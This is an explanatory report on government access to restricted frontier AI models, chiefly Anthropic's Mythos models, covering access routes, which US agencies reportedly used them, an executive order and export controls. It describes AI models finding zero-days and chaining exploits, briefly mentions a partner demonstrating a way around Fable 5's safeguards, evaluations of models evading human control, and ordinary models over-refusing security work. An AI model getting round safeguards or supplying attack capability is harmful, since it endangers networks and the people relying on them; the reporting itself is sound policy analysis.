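# Government access to restricted frontier AI models, and what follows when the recipients are not disclosed

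## What is a restricted frontier model, and why do governments want access to one?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these models and normally sell access to anyone who will pay. In April 2026 Anthropic instead gave a finished model only to organisations it chose, because it judged the model too skilled at breaking into computers to release generally. A restricted (or withheld) model is a finished model that its developer gives only to selected users because of the harm others could do with it. A recipient is an organisation with permission to use one. By early June, Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

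Many of these recipients are undisclosed, meaning neither the developer nor the government has made their access public. Anthropic declined to name the 150 or so organisations it added on 2 June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). One unnamed recipient seems to have been the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the US Defense Department that gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects classified networks. Axios' *Scoop* cites anonymous sources for this. The department was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk at the time.

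### Four kinds of access

News reports often state that an agency "has access" to a model. The phrase can mean four different things, and the answers to most questions about secrecy and control depend on the meaning.

Access for testing lets an evaluator measure what a model can do, usually before release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company gave its withheld model to several outside groups, including government organisations, and they examined its abilities in cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and evading human control. Such access produces an assessment, and the tester does not need to keep the model afterwards.

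Access for use lets the recipient apply the model to its own tasks. The recipient's staff send requests and receive answers over a network, while the model stays on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls. Anthropic's selected partners reach the model this way, through Anthropic's interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The developer therefore keeps some control. Anthropic can switch the service off, and it monitors the traffic for signs of misuse, though it chose not to block suspicious requests from these partners automatically.

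Possessing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, is a much bigger step. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and keep using it after the developer objects. None of the routes Anthropic listed for its partners involves handing over the weights. Classified deployment, in which a model runs on a government's secret networks, is an intermediate case because the developer may still own the model but be unable to see how the agency uses it.

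Some organisations get only a restricted model's findings. Volunteers who maintain free software, for example, need only a report of the flaw the model found in their code. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a clearinghouse that would validate software flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. A small water utility could benefit considerably from such a body without access to a model. The findings are still sensitive, because a list of unrepaired flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

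In practice these arrangements can be hard to tell apart. The same order invites developers to give the government access to any "covered frontier model", one whose cyber abilities the NSA's director has judged to pass a classified threshold. The government may have the model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", the organisations chosen to receive it ahead of general release. The order does not define "trusted partners", as the law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out. It calls for "use" requirements on the government's access but does not limit the 30 days to testing. Whether an agency that receives a model to evaluate may also use it for other work therefore depends on terms that the order leaves others to write.

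### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

The issue began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic did not specifically train to hack. Its hacking skill came with broader gains in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

Mythos Preview can find zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. It can also build exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw to crash a machine or take control of it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, writing for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), say the model's ability to build exploits was one of the main reasons for its restricted release. They were most concerned that it could combine several small footholds into a complete attack.

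*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the simple method behind the results. Anthropic's researchers placed a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model then read the code, ran the program and tested its guesses. Another copy of the model checked whether each reported bug was real and worth attention. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it.

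Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's searches found thousands of serious flaws in total, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In a test on the Firefox browser, Carlini and colleagues got working exploits from Mythos Preview 181 times. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had produced two in several hundred attempts. Expertise also mattered less than before. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and found a complete one in the morning.

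These are the developer's own figures, and some need qualifying. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally confines an attack to one part of the program, and almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs. Anthropic also reported that, in tests by outsiders, the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. No other frontier model had finished that exercise. But the simulation lacked many of a real company's defences, and the model failed at a second simulation, of industrial control systems. In April there was good evidence that Mythos Preview could attack a small, badly defended network on its own, but much less evidence about well-defended networks.

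The main argument for withholding the model concerned timing. When Anthropic made its announcement, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. Anyone who bought access could have looked for the same flaws while software makers were still repairing them. Carlini and colleagues expect models of this kind to favour defenders in the long run, as earlier automated bug-finding tools did, but they thought attackers might gain the advantage first if developers released such models carelessly. The decision was voluntary, as Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of rules for dangerous capabilities, did not require it to hold the model back.

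Anthropic created Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free usage of the model, for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June. Anthropic also predicted there that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, which would make the head start short.

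Withholding a finished model was unusual but had been done before. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi writes that OpenAI held back GPT-2 as a general precaution, without knowing what the model might do, whereas Anthropic had a specific harm in mind.

### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI has also restricted models, at first for a different reason. Its ordinary models refuse many requests that look like hacking, and security staff complained that this hindered legitimate work. OpenAI responded with Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which people and organisations that prove who they are meet fewer refusals. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant tuned for security work, according to CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI explained in *Scaling Trusted Access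 for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it had trained this model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than the public GPT-5.5.

These models are part of Daybreak, a wider programme that OpenAI launched in May. Its stated purpose is to get advanced AI to trusted defenders before attackers use it at scale. Since 10 August it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI tested its models on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95% of them. The general model it is based on completed 1.5%, or 2% with Blue access.

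OpenAI has presented this policy as more open than Anthropic's, and has objected to the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But the difference has narrowed. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed a model called Astra early in August because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, a reason much closer to Anthropic's for holding back Mythos Preview. OpenAI has since released Astra models with standard safeguards. Under its current terms, organisations need Red approval to use the newest Astra model with fewer refusals, and a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. Governments apply through a separate form. An agency may therefore use a version of a publicly sold model that the public cannot get.

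### What governments want the models for

The most obvious motive is defence. Government networks contain a lot of old software, and a model that easily finds flaws can find them there before an intruder does. US agencies wanted Mythos for this purpose, but in June their technology chiefs complained that the White House had given no clear direction on how to obtain or use it (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has the most at stake on the civilian side. It protects civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure.

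Governments also want to know how dangerous the models are. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government. The NSA has also moved into this field. Its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to probe the top models for weaknesses, but cites no named source for this judgement.

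Governments could also use such a model for espionage and attack. A flaw in software that a foreign ministry or an army uses is a way into its systems until someone repairs it, so an intelligence service has an obvious use for a model that finds such flaws by the thousand. But Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with Mythos Preview, and noted that other recipients mostly scanned their own systems.

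Each of these purposes calls for its own rules. A defender should examine only systems that it owns or has permission to examine, as OpenAI's Daybreak terms require, and should report each flaw to whoever can fix it. It also needs continuous access to the model, because software keeps changing. A tester can manage with a few weeks of access, but needs it early, ideally with the safeguards off, and needs enough independence to report bad news. A spy needs the flaw to stay secret and unfixed, so a duty to report every flaw, which is reasonable for a defender, would defeat the purpose. Spying also raises questions about legal authority and oversight that hardly arise when an agency scans its own mail server, and it conflicts with Anthropic's terms for Mythos Preview, which allowed only defensive work.

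Rules of this kind are harder to apply when one agency has several purposes. The NSA defends networks, tests models and collects intelligence abroad, and the model's report of a flaw in a common operating system would be the same for any of those jobs. Someone who knows only that the NSA has access to a model therefore knows very little about which rules should apply.

### Timeline, April to December 2026

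- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- 7 May: OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- 2 June: Anthropic adds about 150 organisations to Glasswing. President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 9 June: Anthropic launches Mythos 5 for selected users and Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded version, for the public.
- 12 June: Anthropic suspends both models (the date is from the news site Red Hot Cyber) after the US government uses export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, an episode described by Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*.
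- 24 June: Parts of the NSA have lost Mythos 5, reports DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.
- 18 July: The Trump administration is dictating which companies get new Anthropic and OpenAI models, reports Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.
- August: OpenAI delays Astra and, on 10 August, opens the two Daybreak tiers. The White House finalises its voluntary testing framework but does not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
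- 6 October: Anthropic starts moving Glasswing members into a three-tier access programme that includes Mythos 5.1.
- 6 December: The NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and sometimes slows them, reports VandeHei.

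## Which US agencies have had access, by what route, and how is it known?

Neither the US government nor Anthropic has published a list of the agencies that have used Mythos. Most of what the public knows comes from news reports, which usually rely on anonymous sources. The rest comes from a few official statements, mainly about testing, and from remarks by named officials, which are usually general. The evidence is good for the NSA and CAISI, weaker for CISA, and very weak for most other departments.

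### The NSA and the unnamed recipients of April

Axios counted around 40 organisations with access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, 12 of which Anthropic had named. The 12 were evidently the eleven outside launch partners plus Anthropic itself, and none was a government agency. That would leave 28 unnamed, but the true number was probably nearer 40, because Anthropic had said at the launch that it was admitting more than 40 organisations besides its launch partners. In June, it put the number of initial partners at roughly 50.

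Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that at the launch an Anthropic official said the company had been briefing CISA, the Commerce Department and "a broader array of actors", but would not say whether it had briefed the Pentagon. A briefing does not imply access to the model, which CISA received only two months after the launch.

Later in April, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, citing two sources. One source said the agency was among the recipients Anthropic had not named, and one said the wider Defense Department was also using the model. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Reuters relayed the story in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, but could not immediately verify it.

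The NSA was an unlikely early user because it belongs to the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company could not take Pentagon contracts. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic could still do business with the rest of the government while the case went on. But the NSA might not have needed a Pentagon contract to join Anthropic's own programme, which offered partners free usage.

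Better evidence came in June, when Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. The Economist's defence editor then posted that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood. The official described the work as red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack their own organisation's networks to find weak points. DiMolfetta reported both accounts. They conflict over what the test showed, but both imply that the NSA had used Mythos. Warner is a named source, although his account is second-hand.

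Other newspapers have since found their own sources. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt the model and support its use. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* adds that the agency was reportedly one of the original 40 recipients, and that it tried the model on its own systems before turning to Microsoft's. In August, current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally, including to test the defences of US military networks. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* listed the NSA among the model's users in May, but this passing mention is much weaker evidence because it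 may only have repeated Axios.

Together, this evidence is enough to treat the NSA's use of Mythos as established, though it is not official confirmation. On a panel in Bethesda, Maryland, in August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said, "We want access to all the models." His statement is good evidence that the agency wants broad access, but it does not establish which models the agency has. DiMolfetta noted that Kosiba did not identify the companies in talks with the NSA or the models it already used, and did not disclose whether any developer had given it an unreleased model.

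### How parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June for organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic described it as an upgrade and said it would deploy it through Project Glasswing "in collaboration with the US government". An agency already in Glasswing could thus move to the stronger model without anyone announcing a new recipient.

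Three days later Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 because of the government's export controls. One of two anonymous sources told DiMolfetta that some NSA analysts then learned on a Friday that they would lose access to the model. The other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. The official who had corrected Warner said the red teams lost access because their authority to use Mythos had come through Project Glasswing.

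This explanation passed from an official to an editor to a post on X, but it is the most specific evidence about the NSA's route. If it is right, the agency's testers were using Mythos as members of a company's programme, as a bank or software firm might, and lost access when the programme could no longer supply the model. Other parts of the NSA seem to have had separate terms, which would fit the second source's "prior arrangements" and DiMolfetta's later remark that the agency had obtained "carveouts" with Anthropic.

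The interruption was short for at least some organizations. In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick approved restoring some access to Mythos 5, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic restored the model to what it called "a set of US organizations" and did not name them. DiMolfetta wrote that by August the administration had lifted the restrictions that affected the NSA. It is not publicly known whether the red teams resumed their work with Mythos.

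### CISA: no access in April, access by mid-June

Two sources told Axios in April that CISA was not on Anthropic's list of recipients, though its defensive role would seem to make it an obvious early one. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce by then, but Axios could not tell whether the turmoil there had slowed its efforts to get the model. National cyber director Sean Cairncross was among the officials negotiating wider civilian access.

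CISA got access to Mythos Preview after negotiations that took some time. On 11 June, Kelley (2026) reported in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* that officials had considered having CISA use the model to scan federal agencies' networks. Six days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA had received full access about a week before. So access began at about the time Kelley's article appeared, and CISA still had no clear guidance from the White House on using the model. CISA also seems to have kept Mythos Preview when Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5, since DiMolfetta's article came out five days after the withdrawal.

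In July, sources told reporters that CISA was using Anthropic's Mythos to scan government code for bugs (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*). According to an inside source cited by CPO Magazine, the work was being done by CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which carries out security assessments and practice attacks for other agencies. The team had reportedly already found a "large number" of flaws, but the sources did not say whose code it had examined.

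All of this comes from anonymous sources, and CPO Magazine noted that nobody had confirmed it publicly. CISA probably did have the model, since the separate reports agree and the details are plausible, but no named person has vouched for this as Warner did for the NSA. It is also unclear how CISA got access. It may have been one of about 150 organisations that Anthropic added to Glasswing on 2 June, roughly a week before CISA's access began, but the White House discussions suggest that the administration made a separate decision.

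### CAISI and its testing agreements

CAISI's access is the best documented in official sources because CAISI announces its agreements with developers. Under an earlier name, it announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to MeriTalk, it has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

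Some of those evaluations covered advanced models that their developers had still not released. The figure is otherwise hard to interpret because it counts evaluations rather than models, and NIST did not say which models CAISI had examined.

Under the agreements, developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can measure what a model can do, as well as how often it refuses. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives CAISI regular feedback. A specialist from another department could therefore work with an unreleased model that has its safeguards removed, even if that department is not itself a recipient.

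The evidence on Mythos itself is weaker. In April, Axios wrote that CAISI had "reportedly" been testing the model, and later that month Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) listed CAISI without qualification among the few agencies with access. Anthropic has said that its outside testers included government organisations. CAISI most likely received Mythos Preview under its existing agreement with Anthropic, but this is inferred from the agreement's purpose.

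CAISI's work has become harder to follow since June. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that administration officials had instructed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the new executive order. CAISI did assess GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, but anyone can download it. The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations, whereas the June order made national security agencies responsible for the new classified tests. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally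 to a White House office.

### Other departments

Most of the evidence about other agencies concerns who wanted Mythos. Axios reported that the Treasury was negotiating for access in April, but the outcome is not public. Axios also reported that an unnamed administration official claimed that month that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's products, and gave the Department of Energy as an example. Sources told Axios that by the end of April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies adopt Mythos despite the supply-chain designation.

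The same official said that "All the intel agencies use Anthropic", but the remark was about the company's models in general, so it does not show that every agency had Mythos. In June, Kelley and DiMolfetta wrote that the intelligence community already had access to Mythos, but they did not say which of its 18 members had it. An agency that analyses satellite images would use the model very differently from one that breaks into networks.

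Many civilian departments were still waiting at that point. Five people told Kelley and DiMolfetta that agency chief information officers, who run the government's computer systems, were frustrated. One said many of these officers "are arbitrarily blocked" and described a general ban on further dealings with Anthropic. Another said nobody had briefed them on the model. Anthropic had held its own briefings for the officers in early May, when the White House had given no guidance. But another person said the complaints varied between agencies and that the national cyber director's office had in some cases lobbied for wider access.

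Cyber Command runs the US military's operations in cyberspace. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that the command was building systems that could switch between models from any company or country. "Our operators are very well set for what they need right now," Novotny said, but he did not say whether they had Mythos.

Axios reported that in April OpenAI was approaching federal, state and foreign government offices about GPT-5.4-Cyber, but did not identify any office that had adopted it. The public therefore knows much less about which agencies use OpenAI's restricted models than about which use Mythos. This may be because reporters have looked less closely at OpenAI. A Pentagon agency's use of products from a company the Pentagon had blacklisted was much more newsworthy than its use of OpenAI's products would have been.

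| Agency | Model and date | Route | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Mythos Preview, by April 2026 | Project Glasswing, at least for its red teams | Anonymous sources to several outlets; Senator Warner's second-hand account |
| NSA, some analysts | Mythos 5, lost in June | Probably the Glasswing upgrade | Two anonymous sources to DiMolfetta |
| NSA | "Versions" of Mythos, August | Special arrangements with Anthropic | Current and former officials to the New York Times |
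| CISA | No access in April; Mythos Preview from about 10 June | Not public | Anonymous sources |
| CAISI | Unnamed models, more than 40 evaluations by 5 May | Testing agreements | Official statement by NIST |
| CAISI | Mythos Preview, by April | Probably its agreement with Anthropic | Press reports; the route is an inference |
| Rest of the Defense Department | Mythos Preview, April | Not public | One anonymous source to Axios |
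| Treasury | In talks over Mythos Preview, April | Not public | Axios; outcome not public |
| Cyber Command | Unnamed commercial models, April | Pilot projects | Named official, who did not claim access to Mythos |

### The routes, and who would learn of each

An agency can join a developer's own programme, as the NSA's red teams reportedly did. The developer decides whether to admit the organisation and then gives its staff access to the model. Anthropic now takes applications from security teams through its Cyber Verification Program and from biomedical researchers through a separate programme. By default, it keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. The developer, the agency and any cloud company that carries the traffic know about such an arrangement, but nobody else would normally find out unless one of them disclosed it.

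Testing agreements are more visible to the public, but only in general terms. The developer signs an agreement with CAISI and later supplies a particular model. CAISI's staff test it, sometimes with colleagues from other agencies, and share their findings with the developer. NIST announces the agreement, so the public knows which companies take part. Only the developer, CAISI and the visiting evaluators know which model is being tested and when. Others may learn this later if CAISI or the developer publishes results.

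Under a direct contract, an agency buys the service from the developer and can negotiate its own terms. Anthropic sells Claude for Government this way. In September, Teresa Carlson, the company's head of public sector, said that any agency that requires FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the government's security approval scheme for cloud services, can use the product. Carlson announced that it now included Fable 5.1, the public model at the time. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reports that Carlson also said Mythos would be available "on the high side", which generally means on classified networks. This is the clearest on-the-record sign that Anthropic intends to put a restricted model on classified government systems, but Carlson did not name an agency that would receive it.

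The Pentagon has contracts of this kind with Anthropic's rivals. By May, SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google had agreed to let it use their models in classified systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The newspaper did not say that any of them was supplying a model it withheld from the public. Contracting officers, agency lawyers and the supplier know what a contract covers. Unclassified contracts, unlike classified ones, usually also appear in public spending records, though the entry may not show which model the agency bought.

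Many agencies buy their software through an intermediary. An agency that already rents computing from Amazon, for example, can choose from the models in Amazon's government cloud, which have included Fable 5.1 since early September. The intermediary knows its customer, but the developer may know less than if it sold to the agency directly. Outsiders can look up which cloud services have federal approval, but this does not show which agencies use which models.

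A contractor may also use a restricted model on an agency's behalf. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 was available in the company's Claude Security product and would soon reach its partners' cyber defence tools. A department that hires a firm with such a tool could receive a list of flaws Mythos found in its systems, and might not know which model had found them. Even a complete list of recipients would not include the department, because it would have received the model's findings but not access to the model.

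The newest route is the voluntary 30-day early-access window in the June executive order. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the administration finished the details in early August and invited Anthropic to a White House meeting about the tests. The official who confirmed this did not immediately explain how the government would report the results.

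Almost nobody outside this scheme would learn that an agency had used it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said the White House planned to share the details only with the companies taking part. CBS News reported that the White House had still not published them on 10 September. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the framework would reportedly not identify the companies it covers, the trusted partners or those who can get early access. It is also unclear when companies began to use the window. In August DiMolfetta noted that Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational or that any company had supplied a model through it. VandeHei's December article, which described the NSA examining unreleased models and sometimes slowing them, suggests that such access has since become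 routine.

### Who has the current models in December 2026

Anthropic launched its newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos is for approved organisations that need to work in those fields. An agency can therefore use most of the model's abilities through Fable without appearing on any list of Mythos recipients, and would need Anthropic's approval only to use the riskier ones.

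It is not publicly known which agencies have that approval. On its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic says only that the model is available to "vetted organizations" and names no government recipients. The NSA is the most likely candidate, given its earlier use of Mythos, its special arrangements with Anthropic and Kosiba's stated wish to have every model. CISA is also plausible, but the press reports of its access date from June and July and concern Mythos Preview or simply "Mythos", and Anthropic has released three newer versions since Preview. An agency with access to one version does not necessarily get the next, as the events of June showed.

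CAISI's agreement with Anthropic would allow it to test Mythos 5.2, and its past practice suggests that it did. It is not publicly known whether the Treasury, the Energy Department, Cyber Command or the rest of the intelligence community have had access to the model. It is also not publicly known which US agencies have applied for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, or which of them OpenAI has approved.

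## Who decides which organisations are admitted?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it chose the recipients itself. By the end of June, the Commerce Secretary had cleared a list of organisations to use Mythos 5, and OpenAI had limited its newest model to about 20 government-approved companies. Officials gained this influence through private objections, requests and one export-control order. Congress had passed no law on how officials should choose recipients.

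### The White House objects to a wider rollout

In late April, Anthropic planned to add about 70 organisations to the 50 or so that already had Mythos Preview. Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that the administration had told the company it disagreed with the plan. Their source was an official who spoke anonymously on 29 April, after the Wall Street Journal had broken the story. According to The Next Web, the White House feared misuse of the model and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without making the model less useful to the government.

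The fear of misuse had some basis. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group in a private online forum gained access to the model without permission, and Bloomberg saw documents about the breach. Every new recipient adds staff and accounts that an intruder could exploit.

The government's worry about computing power was a customer's worry. It wanted other customers to wait so that its own service stayed fast, which had little to do with public safety. This reason is also less well supported, since it comes from the Journal's unnamed sources and Anthropic rejected it. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was discussing additional recipients with the government.

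There is no sign that the White House claimed a legal power to stop the expansion, and at most officials delayed it. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, twice as many as it had proposed in April. It is unclear whether officials had agreed by then, though the spokesperson's remark suggests that Anthropic had at least consulted them.

### Section 3 of the executive order, clause by clause

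President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same day. Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave three officials 60 days to set up a system for the most capable models. The officials were the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the NSA's director, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through CISA's director. All three had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Secretary.

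Clause (a) requires the officials to develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models to designate after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. None of those consulted has a veto. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the threshold is classified, so the public cannot check a model against it. The director can designate a model without the developer's consent, but designation alone places no duty on the developer.

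Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework with three parts. In the first, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify as covered.

The second part lets the developer give the government up to 30 days of access ahead of a planned release to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to get access. Latham & Watkins point out that the 30 days run before the release to partners, which precedes the public release. A hospital or power company on the list could therefore get the model a month after the government does. According to The Record, an earlier draft of the order set the review period at 90 days, and AI companies had reportedly pressed for 14.

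The third part, on admission, lets developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. It does not specify who decides when a developer and an official disagree. It also includes no selection criteria, duty to publish the list or right of appeal. Under section 5, the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so an organisation that officials turn down cannot sue under it.

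Under clause (c), nobody may read section 3 as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The clause does not take away powers that agencies have under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers.

Section 2 of the order also instructs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order's examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The government was therefore asking for a rather different set of recipients from Glasswing's published list of launch partners, which large technology companies dominated.

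### The June directive and the Commerce Department's list

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other laws. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. This is much better documented than most of what happened in 2026, because Anthropic announced the directive, a US official confirmed it to Bloomberg, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

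Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that, with immediate effect, the company needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagree about why this was necessary. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the government's case as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow technique, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws. It said that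 other public models could find the same flaws and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. No independent account of the demonstration is public, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

The legal basis was also in doubt. Under export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Mythos 5 over the internet never receives the model itself. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

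Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the authority at least plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack might be controlled technology whether or not the model is. But Rozenshtein was writing the day before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which came later, points out that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet the directive covered foreigners of every nationality. Commerce could argue that giving access to a model amounts to releasing it, because rivals can copy the model by training their own on its answers. The essay finds little support for this in the existing rules and calls the directive's legal backing "novel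 and uncertain".

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Some NSA analysts also lost access to the model, a side effect that a review might have caught.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reported. The list reportedly included more than 100 US organisations, which Anthropic said "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Fable 5 still required a licence until 30 June, when a third letter ended the requirement for both models after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News'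 *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

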